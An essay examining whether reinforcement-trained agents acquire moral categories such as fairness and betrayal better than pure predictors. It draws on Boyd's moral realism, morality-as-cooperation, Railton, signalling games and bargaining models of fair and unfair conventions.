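# Do agents trained to act and cooperate acquire moral categories that pure predictors miss?

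## What is being asked, and what would count as having a moral category

Moral categories are the classes into which people sort acts, persons and arrangements when they use words such as fair, dishonest or treacherous. Philosophers call these classes moral kinds. Where they come from is an old question, and according to one family of answers, an idea such as cheating is closer to a tool than to a description. On this view, people sort conduct into fair and unfair, or loyal and disloyal, because it helps them do what living together requires, such as dividing food, keeping agreements and settling quarrels.

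Machine learning lets us test part of this question experimentally. Some artificial learners only predict what people say and do, while others act, deal with partners and face the consequences. If moral categories exist to solve practical problems, a learner that faces those problems might acquire the categories better than one that only predicts. But it is also reasonable to guess that predictors would acquire them just as well, because people constantly talk about fairness and betrayal and often act on what they say, so a learner may have to acquire these categories to predict people well.

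### Predictors, agents and mixtures

A pure predictor is trained only to predict accurately, for example the next word in a text or the next move in a recorded game. What later happens to the writer or the player does not affect its training score. An interacting agent acts among other agents and is trained on the rewards that follow, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. If such an agent cheats a partner and the partner stops dealing with it, its later rewards fall, which changes what it does next time.

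Most language models in use today are trained with a mixture of prediction and other methods. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then put it through post-training. Part of post-training is still prediction, but on better-chosen data, as the model learns to reproduce demonstrations. In another part, people, or a second model that stands in for them, compare answers, and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers also reward models for finishing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Preferences and task rewards bring a model closer to an interacting agent, though often only part of the way, because the model cannot rob a rater by giving an answer, as it could rob a partner by acting.

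So when a chat assistant correctly calls something a betrayal, it may have learned to do so from the novels in its training text, from the raters, or from both. Cleaner evidence comes from the two ends of the range, base models before any post-training and small agents trained without text. Even base models are indirectly exposed to cooperation, since the people who wrote their training text had to get along with one another.

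### A problem that two players cannot solve separately

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their points, with the row player's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
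|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the row player 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is better either way, and the partner can reason identically, so two sensible players finish with 1 point each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Cooperation can earn more than defection when the game is repeated. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, steady cooperation earns 30 points, while steady defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A learner trained on reward can discover this. If it can tell which round is the last, it can also discover that cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns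 32.

In the table, defecting in the tenth round is the same move whether the player is betraying a partner who has cooperated, retaliating against one who has not, or making a mistake. People have different words for these cases and judge them quite differently. A learner might play the game superbly without having anything that corresponds to these moral differences.

### Categories that fit a purpose

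The philosopher Richard Boyd offers an account of what it would take to get such a category right without relying on strict definitions. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) describes many real kinds as clusters of properties that causes hold together. Members of a biological species, for example, share features of body and behaviour. Not every member has all of these features, but they occur together far too often for chance, partly because of interbreeding. Boyd calls this homeostasis, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Investigation settles which properties belong in the cluster. Some cases will stay borderline, such as a population halfway between a parent species and a new one, and a sharper definition would only impose a boundary that does not exist in nature. Boyd's everyday example of a word that works this way is "healthy".

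The clusters are justified by their usefulness. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that anyone who wants to explain things or generalise to new cases must accommodate categories to the causal structure of the world. Accommodation is a fit between a category and the causal facts that matter to some purpose, and how much of it is needed depends on that purpose. Biologists cannot define "gene" as they please, but the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary because nobody uses fish forks to explain or predict much. Being legally married in New York State lies in between, because the law requires consent, which has real psychological content, but whether the member of the clergy was properly ordained also matters legally.

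Boyd thinks moral goodness is more like a species than like a fork. People have needs, including friendship, control over their own lives and cooperation with others. Satisfying one need in moderation tends to help satisfy the others, and attitudes and institutions such as mutual respect and political democracy help maintain this mutual support. For Boyd, goodness is this cluster together with the mechanisms that sustain it. He compares this to car design, where economy, comfort and handling compete at the extremes, but a good engineer finds ways to get more of each.

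This is a version of what philosophers call Cornell realism, which is usually defended on the grounds that moral properties help explain what happens. As Oliveira and Perrine describe this defence in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, knowing that someone has a depraved character lets us guess how that person will behave in a new situation, and a list of the underlying physical and psychological details would not support the same guess. They object that moral explanations lack the authority of scientific ones in settling what exists. If the defence succeeded, though, moral kinds would be good tools for prediction, so learning them would help a pure predictor of human affairs.

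The picture changes if the purpose of moral categories is practical. The philosopher David Brink has proposed that moral terms refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. (*Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects that this commits Brink to anti-realism about truth, an awkward result for a moral realist.) A practical purpose need not make fairness an arbitrary convention, like using a particular fork for fish. Some ways of dividing a catch will fail because the people who get little can fight, leave, or refuse to go out in the boat again. Causal facts can therefore constrain practical categories as strictly as they constrain explanatory ones, but the relevant facts are about what keeps people working together.

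The two sets of facts overlap a good deal, and the dispute about predictors and agents concerns where they differ. Someone who only has to forecast losses can group a thief with a clumsy partner if both cause the same financial loss, but someone who must decide whether to punish them has to tell them apart. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor criticises property-cluster accounts of categories on related grounds, because payoffs can set a category's boundaries where similarity would not.

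Boyd also holds that a word refers to a kind when causal links between the kind and the use of the word tend, over time, to make what people say with it roughly true. On his account, these links run through a whole community and include deference to those who know better. A learner that has only text might therefore be able to borrow the reference of "betrayal" from people who have been betrayed. But Boyd also thinks that much moral knowledge is experimental, which means that someone has to run the experiment before others can read about the result. For example, nobody could have understood what democracy does for human goods until the first limited democracies existed.

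### Which problems the categories might solve

"Living together" is too vague to test. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) make it specific with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. They propose that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation, a theory they call morality-as-cooperation. They take seven types of cooperation from biology and game theory and match each to a moral value. To see whether people everywhere approve of the seven behaviours, they searched ethnographic records of 60 societies. The last column gives the number of societies in which they found recorded approval of each behaviour.

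| Problem | Cooperative behaviour | Moral value | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources to relatives | Helping kin | Family values | 47 |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | Loyalty | 44 |
| Exchange that free riders can exploit | Returning favours and injuries | Reciprocity | 43 |
| Conflict, from the stronger side | Displaying courage | Bravery | 32 |
| Conflict, from the weaker side | Deferring to superiors | Respect | 35 |
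| Dividing a disputed resource | Sharing it out or compromising | Fairness | 9 |
| Disputes over who holds what | Respecting prior possession | Property rights | 54 |

The scheme separates problems of exchange from problems of bargaining, which people conflate in ordinary talk. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a problem of exchange, where the wrongs are cheating and free-riding. Fairness belongs to bargaining, where the parties all prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which. A learner could do well at one kind of problem and badly at the other.

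In 3,460 paragraphs of ethnography, the researchers found 962 cases in which people treated one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of them, people treated it as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open stealing because it showed that the thief was not afraid. This is impressive evidence against the idea that any behaviour is considered good somewhere. It is weaker evidence that cooperation explains morality, and it is weakest for fairness, where it rests on 17 paragraphs.

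The trouble with fairness began in the coding, where the researchers counted a division as fair only if it settled or headed off a dispute. Two authors and an independent coder agreed on 22 paragraphs. The authors marked 37 more that the coder did not, and the coder marked 148 that the authors did not, mostly cases of general sharing. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Competent adults with a written definition could not at first agree on where fairness stops and generosity starts, so it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard.

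In a comment printed with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that facing the problems of cooperation is not enough to produce moral notions, an objection that also applies to artificial agents. Animals of many species cooperate and respond differently to those who do not, yet rats and dogs presumably have no notion of right or duty. People might simply like cooperation, as they like ice cream. Bloom also thinks that morality is wider than cooperation. People care how others treat the dead, and when they are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig, they are not objecting to how well he cooperates.

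Sentimentalism, a rival tradition, would favor the predictor. *Questioning origins* describes sentimentalists as holding that the things people call wrong have nothing in common except that humans are disposed to disapprove of them. If that were so, an agent without human feelings could play cooperation games forever without acquiring the category, whereas a good predictor of human reactions might get quite close.

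### Railton's children

Railton's (2020) *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* makes the strongest case for learning ethics by taking part, though it also gives prediction much of the credit. Railton starts with infants, who depend on the people around them for everything and so have nothing more important to model. By nine months they can infer other people's goals from their behaviour. By the end of the first year they have begun to tell deliberate acts from accidents, which helps them predict what someone will do next and judge whether that person means harm. They also watch how adults treat third parties, and what they see affects whom they later imitate.

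Toddlers also cooperate. In their second year, they help adults, even strangers, finish a task that has gone wrong, and they share what they gain from a joint task with their partner, without encouragement or promise of reward. Railton regards this as a default, in which children cooperate first and become more selective with experience. He argues that a child who withheld trust until she had proof that it was safe would never have the interactions that could provide it. This is persuasive for a child, because so much of what she knows about people has to come from direct experience, but less clearly persuasive for a model trained on millions of accounts of trust kept and broken.

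At three or four, children in a range of cultures question rules from authority figures when they think the rules are harmful or unfair, and they give that as their reason. They also try to stop wrongs done to others. Railton takes this as a sign that direct teaching is not the main source of their ethics.

Some of Railton's evidence about adults comes from polls of his students in lectures on trolley problems, stories in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts. About 80% of the students would switch the trolley to a track where it kills one person, and about 75% say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. To test whether they were only recoiling from using their hands, Railton asked about a case in which one beckons to the man from a distance and he walks in front of the trolley. Between 60% and 70% said that one should not beckon. But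 70% to 90% said that one should wave the five workers to safety even when doing so would draw a different man onto the track.

Trust did line up with the verdicts. Most students said they would trust a roommate less after a push or a beckoning, while most said their trust would not change if the roommate had thrown the switch or waved. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it. These were keypad votes in a lecture hall, and he calls them only suggestive. Still, we would expect this pattern if sorting acts into moral categories helps people choose whom to deal with.

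Applied to machines, the strongest form of the hypothesis is that ethical competence grows with the ability to build and sustain shared work, so engineers could not add or remove it separately. An artificial agent that learned to work well with others would also be learning ethics, and would lose much of its general intelligence if it lost the ethics. Railton cites psychopathy as a case where the two fail together. His claim is about the ability to sustain a community, so it is consistent with a clever exploiter living off one that other people maintain.

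Railton sides only partly with the agents. He also points to language systems that acquired grammar and meaning from prediction, and wonders whether similar learning could extract the ethically relevant structure of human dealings. He imagines machines that watch countless hours of behaviour and predict the next second, then the next minute. He also imagines machines as apprentices and partners, and self-driving cars that learn when to push in and when to give way at a crowded bridge. He leaves open whether a learner needs prediction, participation or both, and says he has no expertise in building such systems.

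### Four tests

Experiments can help answer the question only if researchers agree on what shows that a learner has a moral category and not just a habit that happened to be rewarded. The four tests below draw on the points above and run from easiest to hardest.

1. The learner sorts familiar cases as people do. It groups the acts that people call cheating and leaves out the ones they call bad luck. This is a low bar, and the fairness coders are a reminder to measure how far people agree with one another before marking a machine down.

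2. The learner extends the sorting to new cases. Railton's students could judge the beckoning story although it looked unlike the footbridge. A learner that has memorised examples, or tuned itself to one game, will go wrong when the payoffs, the partners or the wording change.

3. The learner tells a moral breach from a breach of an arbitrary norm. A norm is a shared sorting of behaviour into permitted and forbidden, backed by sanctions, which are costs or benefits that others impose in response. Some norms prevent no harm at all. Eating fish with the wrong fork and eating another person's fish may both bring a scolding, and a learner that attends only to scoldings will put them in one class. Young children who object to a harmful rule, whoever issued it, are already doing better than that. The border is open to dispute, as Bloom's example of the dead suggests, so the clear cases have to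 carry the test.

4. The learner uses the sorting when it acts and when it sanctions. It keeps faith with a partner who has kept faith, and it treats a traitor differently from a partner who slipped. Cooperation alone does not pass, since the player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has cooperated nearly all the time. A pure predictor does not act at all, so the test applies to it only after somebody lets its predictions choose the moves.

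## Signalling games: categories drawn by payoff, not by similarity

The simplest learners that could acquire a category by acting are two players who share a payoff and start without a language. The philosopher David Lewis described a game between such players in 1969 to explain how words could get meanings that nobody had agreed on beforehand. His signalling game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world. The sender sees the state and sends a signal to the receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both players earn a reward if the act suits the state, and neither does otherwise.

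*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the two perfect arrangements for a game with two states and two signals. Signal 0 can stand for state 0 and signal 1 for state 1, or the other way round. Both arrangements have the same payoff, so the players end up with one or the other by chance.

*Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds* (Barrett 2007) shows how players can learn to signal successfully through a very crude form of reinforcement learning. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. On every play, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal written on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act written on it. After a success, each player returns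 the ball and adds another of the same type, which makes the same draw from that urn more likely in future. After a failure, they only return the balls.

With two equally likely states, this always ends in perfect signalling. With more states, the players can get stuck, for instance by using two signals for one state and the third for both of the others. In Barrett's simulations of a million plays each, about 10% of runs with three states and three signals had success rates below 80%, as did 59% of runs with eight of each. Removing a ball after each failure helps a good deal. The players don't need to understand anything, since an act "matches" a state only in the sense that it gets reinforced. We can use the games to work out where the boundaries of a useful category will fall, but not whether anyone grasps the category.

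### When neighbouring states call for similar acts

Many things people talk about, such as ripeness, distance and temperature, vary by degree. The linguist Gerhard Jäger adapted the signalling game to such cases in 2007. In his similarity-maximising (sim-max) game, the states are points in a space, and each state has an ideal act. The payoff falls gradually as the receiver's act gets further from that ideal. An apple slightly past its best is still worth eating, so one word, "ripe", can cover a range of apples.

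People use few words for many states partly because words take effort to learn and remember. In *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, O'Connor (2015) works out what follows if every signal carries a small penalty. In a game with 100 states on a line, let the players lose one point for each step between the ideal act and the act chosen. With *n* signals, they do best to divide the line into *n* equal stretches and answer each signal with the act that suits the middle of its stretch. They then miss by about 25/*n* steps on average. If each of the *n* signals carries a penalty of *c* points, the total loss is about 25/*n* + *cn*, which is smallest when *n* is near 5/√*c*. The players do best with two signals when the penalty is 5 points, and with five when it is 1 point.

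*Games and Kinds* (O'Connor, 2019) uses sim-max games to argue against Boyd's picture of kinds as clusters of properties, although categories like these seem to support it because they keep similar things together. One of its two results is that a term can respect similarity and still be conventional. Suppose three states lie on a line and the players have two signals. They can divide the line after the first state or after the second. Both divisions keep neighbours together and give the same payoff, but neither language has an exact translation for the other's word for two states. Barrett finds that categories can also be drawn in different ways in games without any similarity between states. *Conventionality and causality in Lewis-type evolutionary prediction games* (Purves, 2018) extends the sceptical argument to models with a richer causal structure.

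This result counts against the idea that agents learn categories better by acting than by predicting. When a boundary is set by convention, agents that learn only from one another may draw it in a different place than people do. They may do just as well among themselves but then misunderstand us. A predictor trained on human usage would draw the boundary where people do.

### Six sizes of catch

The other result in *Games and Kinds* is that if the function of words is to help people act successfully, and success depends on something other than clusters of properties, we should not expect words to match those clusters.

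An invented fishing village shows how this can happen. Boats come home with catches of six equally common sizes, from 1 (smallest) to 6 (largest). A crew with a catch of size 1 or 2 has been loafing while others fed it. Catches of size 3, 4 or 5 come from honest work. A crew can land a catch of size 6 only by emptying the spawning ground that next year's fish depend on. The village therefore does best if it punishes crews with catches of size 1, 2 or 6 and leaves the rest alone. A lookout sees each catch and raises one of two flags. An elder on the beach sees only the flag and decides whether to punish the crew.

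If the lookout sorts catches by similarity, one flag means a catch of 1, 2 or 3 and the other means 4, 5 or 6. The elder's best plan is then to punish the crew at the first flag and leave them alone at the second.

| Catch | Right response | Response when sorted by similarity | Response when sorted by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punish | Punish | Punish |
| 2 | Punish | Punish | Punish |
| 3 | Leave alone | Punish (wrong) | Leave alone |
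| 4 | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 5 | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 6 | Punish | Leave alone (wrong) | Punish |
| Right | | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Moving the cut to between 2 and 3 would raise the score to five. No single cut reaches six, because the loafers and the plunderers are at opposite ends of the line.

*Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor, 2014) makes the more general point that similarity enters a sim-max game only through the payoffs. Two states that look nothing alike should count as the same point in the space if the same acts earn the same rewards in both, so for the village, catches 1, 2 and 6 are one point. O'Connor imagines vervet monkeys that can escape leopards and human hunters by the same route and so have no reason to put the two in separate categories. Human colour vision works a bit like this too. Surfaces that reflect light in nearly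 the same way look alike to us, but so do some that reflect it quite differently.

Most possible payoffs cut across similarity. If six states are ordered by similarity, there are 64 ways to assign "punish" or "leave alone" to them, and a single cut, or none, gets every case right in only 12. With 20 states, the count is 40 out of more than a million. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* uses much more general mathematics to make a similar argument. It argues that senses shaped by natural selection cannot represent the world's structure accurately, because almost all possible payoff functions do not preserve that structure. The argument gives every payoff function equal weight, and the paper places the burden of proof on anyone who prefers another weighting.

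That burden looks lighter than the paper allows. O'Connor had already pointed out that a leopard 20 feet away and a leopard 21 feet away call for the same response, and many real payoffs are similarly continuous. A strong anti-realist must assume that payoffs have little to do with how things are, and nothing in the games supports that. More plausibly, a payoff category consists of a few connected stretches, such as 1 and 2 together with 6. Close neighbours mostly share a category, but distant cases may also belong to it.

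### Predicting catches and predicting people

Two learners that only predict now receive the village's records. The first, a feature predictor, sees a list of catches. It compresses the list by giving each catch one of two labels, and must then guess the catch's size from its label. The best labels are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, with guesses of 2 and 5 and a total squared error of 4 over the six sizes. With the payoff groups, {1, 2, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, the best guesses are 3 and 4 and the total is 16, only slightly better than the 17.5 from using no labels. A feature predictor that minimises this error will therefore choose the first grouping over the one the village uses.

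The other learner, a response predictor, receives each catch together with what the elder did about it. To predict the elder, it has to separate 1, 2 and 6 from 3, 4 and 5, which it will learn to do from a handful of examples. It recovers the payoff groups exactly, though it eats no fish and loses nothing if the spawning ground dies. It can do this because the villagers have already suffered the consequences and changed their behaviour, and the records reflect that change.

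A language model is closer to the response predictor, because the text it learns from was written by people who act. A newspaper describes how much money a treasurer moved between accounts, which is a feature, and then reports that the members felt betrayed and voted the treasurer out, which is a response. Predicting the next word well requires learning both, which is a reason to expect moral distinctions inside models trained only on text. But the records are uneven. If catches of size 6 were rare and the elder's response to them went mostly unrecorded, a predictor that filled gaps from neighbouring cases would predict "leave alone". Actors also have trouble with rare cases. Barrett notes that under simple reinforcement, players may use all their signals for the common states and ignore the rest, since nothing penalises them for it.

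A defender of property clusters could also object that the feature predictor was given too few features. Catches 1, 2 and 6 differ widely in size, but each leaves the rest of the village with less to eat. If the predictor's features also included next year's catches and the neighbours' complaints, the payoff groups may show up as clusters. This objection seems right, and it weakens any quick argument from *Games and Kinds* to the conclusion that predictors miss moral categories. Whether they do depends on whether their data include the consequences that made those categories worth having.

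A category may also depend on values that never show up as a difference in the data. The essay *unnatural categories* compares a poison that destroys one kidney with a poison that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second fatal, because they care far more about the brain. According to the essay, a machine could learn such a category from examples, agree with its teachers on every case they tried, and still go wrong on a case they never thought of. The response predictor could fail in the same way, because the old records fit more than one answer for a catch of size 7, or for one made up entirely of a fish nobody has seen before.

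### When the fish run short

Suppose the fish become scarcer, so that a catch of size 5 now does the damage that only size 6 used to do. The right response in state 5 changes from leaving alone to punishing. The old payoff groups still give the right act in five of the six states. The similarity groups do worse. The best response to {4, 5, 6} is now to punish, as it already was for {1, 2, 3}, so the elder would do just as well to ignore the flags and punish everyone.

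Villagers who keep the old sorting eat less, which gives them a reason to revise it. Barrett expects that, in general, a language that serves the payoffs of a game will change when the game does. But simple reinforcement adapts slowly. Suppose the lookout's urn for size 5 holds 1,000 balls for the flag that means "leave alone" and one for the flag that means "punish". The elder responds to both flags as before, but only the "punish" flag now earns a reward. On average, it takes about 8,500 more catches of that size before the lookout is equally likely to raise either flag. *Learning to signal in a dynamic world* (2012) studies games in which the right act for a state keeps changing. Simple reinforcement and a version with forgetting both failed to produce signalling in these games. Learners that discounted older experience succeeded, although the meanings of their signals drifted. So acting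 gives a learner access to the new payoffs, but the learner also needs a learning rule that can use them.

The response predictor is delayed mainly because it depends on other people to find out first. In all the old records, the elder leaves size 5 alone, so the predictor can't learn otherwise until the villagers have changed their practice and someone has written it down. After that it may catch up quickly. With 1,000 old records of size 5, a predictor that simply follows the majority needs just over 1,000 new ones, far fewer than the crude actor needed. A predictor that gives recent records more weight needs fewer still.

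Written records can shorten the wait because people give reasons in them. If the elder once wrote that catches of size 6 are punished to save next year's fish, a predictor that also reads about the shrinking stock might work out what will happen to catches of size 5 before anyone is punished for one. It could not work this out from pairs of catches and responses alone.

The change also shows why a learner should keep more than the payoff groups. An elder who knows only the flags cannot tell size 5 from sizes 3 and 4, and the village can adapt only because the lookout still sees six sizes. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) use evolutionary simulations to argue that a creature whose goals vary but whose senses stay the same needs those senses to represent the world accurately, because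 what is useless for today's goal may matter for tomorrow's.

### Can both sortings be real?

The cluster view rests on the idea that good categories support generalisation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "water" and "dog" with "things to take from one's home during a fire", a class whose members share little beyond the property that picks them out. The punishable catches can look like such a class. But the fire category is more useful than "dog" to someone whose house is burning, and O'Connor calls the assumption that property clusters lead straightforwardly to successful generalisation dubious.

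O'Connor also notes that defenders of clusters can respond by accepting promiscuous realism, which Corns, in *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds*, defines as the view that there are many equally legitimate ways of classifying the world's entities. *Mousetraps and kinds* (2020) gives an everyday example. Biology classifies cats but not mousetraps, yet for someone with mice in the kitchen the two are competitors and, to that extent, the same kind of thing. Likewise, "small catch" and "catch that harms the village" can both be real kinds. On this view, the feature predictor has correctly found a real classification of fish, but one that is useless to the elder.

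Boyd could accept much of this, since accommodation was always relative to a purpose. But then calling a moral category real says rather little, because so many other groupings are equally real. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, proposes a stricter standard that keeps the link to purposes. Natural kinds are the categories that best serve us and would also best serve a wide range of agents with other aims and abilities. The harmful catches do fairly well by that standard, since anyone who hopes to eat fish next year needs to recognise them, whatever else they want. But a merchant who is passing through and buys by weight would find the similarity groups more useful.

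## Bargaining games: when learners arrive at fair shares and when they do not

The players in a signalling game want the same thing, so neither has a reason to object to a code that works. When players divide a good, though, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Game theorists study this problem with the demand game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two players each claim a share without knowing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the whole, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise neither gets anything.

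The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagines two players dividing a chocolate cake that came to them as a windfall and will spoil if they fail to agree. Neither is more entitled to it, so an equal split seems the obvious answer. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that people do split equally in experiments with this simple game. But self-interest alone does not single out the equal split. If one player is going to claim 90%, the other can do no better than claim 10%, and the same is true of any pair of claims that adds up to the whole.

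Skyrms asked whether a population could come to claim half without anyone having an idea of fairness. In the model, members of a very large population pair up at random and play, each with a fixed claim. Claims become more common when they earn more than the average and rarer when they earn less. This rule, the replicator dynamics, comes from biology but can also describe people who copy whoever is doing well. Skyrms notes in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that it is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning, so the results bear, at least roughly, on agents trained on reward.

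The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports that in simulations of dividing a ten-slice cake, with starting populations chosen at random, everyone ended up claiming five slices about 62% of the time. Alexander and Skyrms ran a version of the simulation 100,000 times.

| Where the population ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 slices | 62,209 |
| Some claim 4, the others 6 | 27,469 |
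| Some claim 3, the others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some claim 2, the others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some claim 1, the others 9 | 38 |

Cutting the cake into more or fewer slices made little difference, with equal division winning in 57% to 63% of runs. These figures assume that every starting population is equally likely, which simplifies the modelling but isn't based on data about real societies.

### Why an unequal mixture can last

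A population can get stuck even in the simplest version of the game, which allows only three possible claims. Suppose half the players are modest and claim 1/3 of the cake, while the other half are greedy and claim 2/3. Modest players always get 1/3, because their claim is compatible with any other. Greedy players get 2/3 when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet another greedy one, so they also average 1/3. Since both types do equally well, neither displaces the other.

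A newcomer who claims 1/2 gets it when the partner is modest and gets nothing when the partner is greedy. The newcomer therefore averages 1/4, and no one imitates the newcomer. In general, a player who claims half does better than a modest player only if fewer than a third of the population is greedy.

In this mixture, two modest players leave a third of the cake unclaimed and two greedy players lose all of it, so on average a third of the cake is wasted. Everyone would do better if they all claimed 1/2, since each would then get 1/2, but no player can bring that about alone.

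The economist Peyton Young showed that a population can escape unequal division if players sometimes try a claim at random. If they do so rarely enough, the population will spend almost all its time at equal division in the very long run. Alexander and Skyrms find this explanation unsatisfying because it needs so much time. A population of 10,000 stuck with claims of four and six slices would escape only if 1,334 of the players who claim six tried claiming five at the same moment.

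### When like meets like

Skyrms's results change a great deal if players tend to meet others who make the same claim. Let *e* measure this tendency, so that *e* = 0 means random pairing and *e* = 1 means that players meet only their own type. A newcomer who claims half then sometimes meets another newcomer, and they split the whole cake. Against the unequal mixture, the newcomer's average share rises from 1/4 to 1/4 + *e*/2, which is more than the existing players' average of 1/3 once *e* is above 1/6. At *e* = 0.2, the newcomer averages 0.35 and the mixture does not last. Skyrms proves that at this value of *e*, every starting population that contains all three types ends at equal division.

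Playing only with neighbours has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one if that neighbour had done better than the player had. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, usually within about 16 rounds of copying. It failed only when fewer than 17 players had started by claiming half. When each player instead met eight random strangers every round, the success rate fell back to about 70%.

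A patch of players who claim five slices grows because those inside it deal only with one another, and each collects 40 slices from eight neighbours. A player just outside who claims six may have three of them as neighbours and get nothing from those three, so can collect at most 30 slices from the other five neighbours. This gives players outside the patch a reason to switch to five and players at its edge no reason to switch to six.

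Real encounters may not work this way. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) reproduced Skyrms's main results in a finite population but questioned his reliance on like meeting like. Their model also allows players to tend to meet partners unlike themselves, which would suit greedy players very well because they earn only from modest ones. If players can choose their partners, some will look for their own kind and others for someone to exploit.

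### Groups that can see each other

So far the players have been indistinguishable. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) gave each of 100 agents a visible tag, dark or light, that did not affect what the agent could do. Each agent could claim 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. It remembered the claims of its last 20 partners of each tag and usually made the claim that would have earned it the most against them, but occasionally chose at random.

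This rule makes agents concede quite early. Suppose 9 of an agent's last 20 dark partners claimed 70 and the other 11 claimed 50. A claim of 50 then succeeds 11 times in 20 and yields 27.5 on average, while a claim of 30 always succeeds and yields 30. The agent should therefore claim 30, even though most of those partners claimed only half. Dark agents who meet such an agent learn that claiming 70 earns them more.

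In one run, after 225 rounds, agents with the same tag split equally with each other, but when dark and light agents met, the dark agent claimed 70 and the light agent 30. In another run, the dark agents again shared equally among themselves, while the light agents got the smaller share from dark ones and also kept failing to agree with each other. All the agents followed the same rule, and only accidents in their early encounters decided which group got the larger share.

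Axtell and colleagues show that equal sharing is still favoured in the very long run if memories are long, the population is large enough and random claims are rare. But a population can take an extremely long time to get there. Even with only ten agents of each tag and memories of ten encounters, transitions out of an established class system were too rare for them to study.

*Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022) surveys two decades of such models and restates the argument of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*. It argues that unfair conventions can arise as long as people recognise social categories, treat members of different categories differently, and learn to do what benefits them, even if nobody is prejudiced or uses force.

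Differences in power make unfairness more likely. In these models, a group has more power if its members have more to fall back on when a bargain fails. An agent with nothing to fall back on, facing partners who claim either 50 or 70, should claim only 30 once more than 40% of them claim 70. An agent who still gets 20 after a failed bargain should keep claiming 50 until more than two thirds of them claim 70. The stronger group is slower to accept small shares, so the weaker group often learns to accept them first.

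Group size can matter for a related reason. If a population is split into groups of 90 and 10 and meetings are random, about 91% of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while only about 10% of a majority member's are with the minority. The minority therefore learns faster how to deal with the other group. It often learns to make small, safe claims first, and the majority then learns to exploit them. The effect can reverse in games where large claims yield more on average.

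O'Connor also reports that unfair conventions can be prevented by letting agents change their tags. Those who get less move to the group that gets more, and the population behaves as if it had no groups. The models suggest that moral education will achieve little by itself, because one light agent who starts claiming 50 from dark agents gets nothing. Many have to change their claims together, which O'Connor thinks may be why social change so often involves protest.

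### A category of fairness or a habit of claiming

Alexander and Skyrms call the equal split fair but add that little depends on the word. D'Arms and colleagues have substantial doubts about how a tendency to claim half relates to a concept of justice. The models with groups give good reason to share those doubts. An agent in a society of equal shares and an agent in a class society each have a memory of past claims and the same rule for choosing the most profitable reply. If they swapped memories, each would behave as the other had. Nothing in either agent marks one arrangement as fair and the other as unfair.

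These agents learn to sort their partners by an arbitrary tag, and the sorting helps them cooperate. In a population without tags that is stuck with modest and greedy claims, much of the cake goes to waste. Once dark agents always claim 70 from light ones and light agents always claim 30 in return, dealings between the two groups waste nothing, just as with equal shares. This counts against the idea that moral categories are whatever solves the problems of living together, because a discriminatory convention prevents waste as well as a fair one does.

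A defender of the idea can answer that the demand game leaves out many of the ways people can respond to a low share. People who get 30 can complain, compare what they got, organise or leave, and a category of unfair shares would help them do so. In the model they can only make another claim, and no one else can punish a greedy player on their behalf. This answer seems right to me, but a defender who gives it concedes that bargaining experience of this sort is not enough to produce the category.

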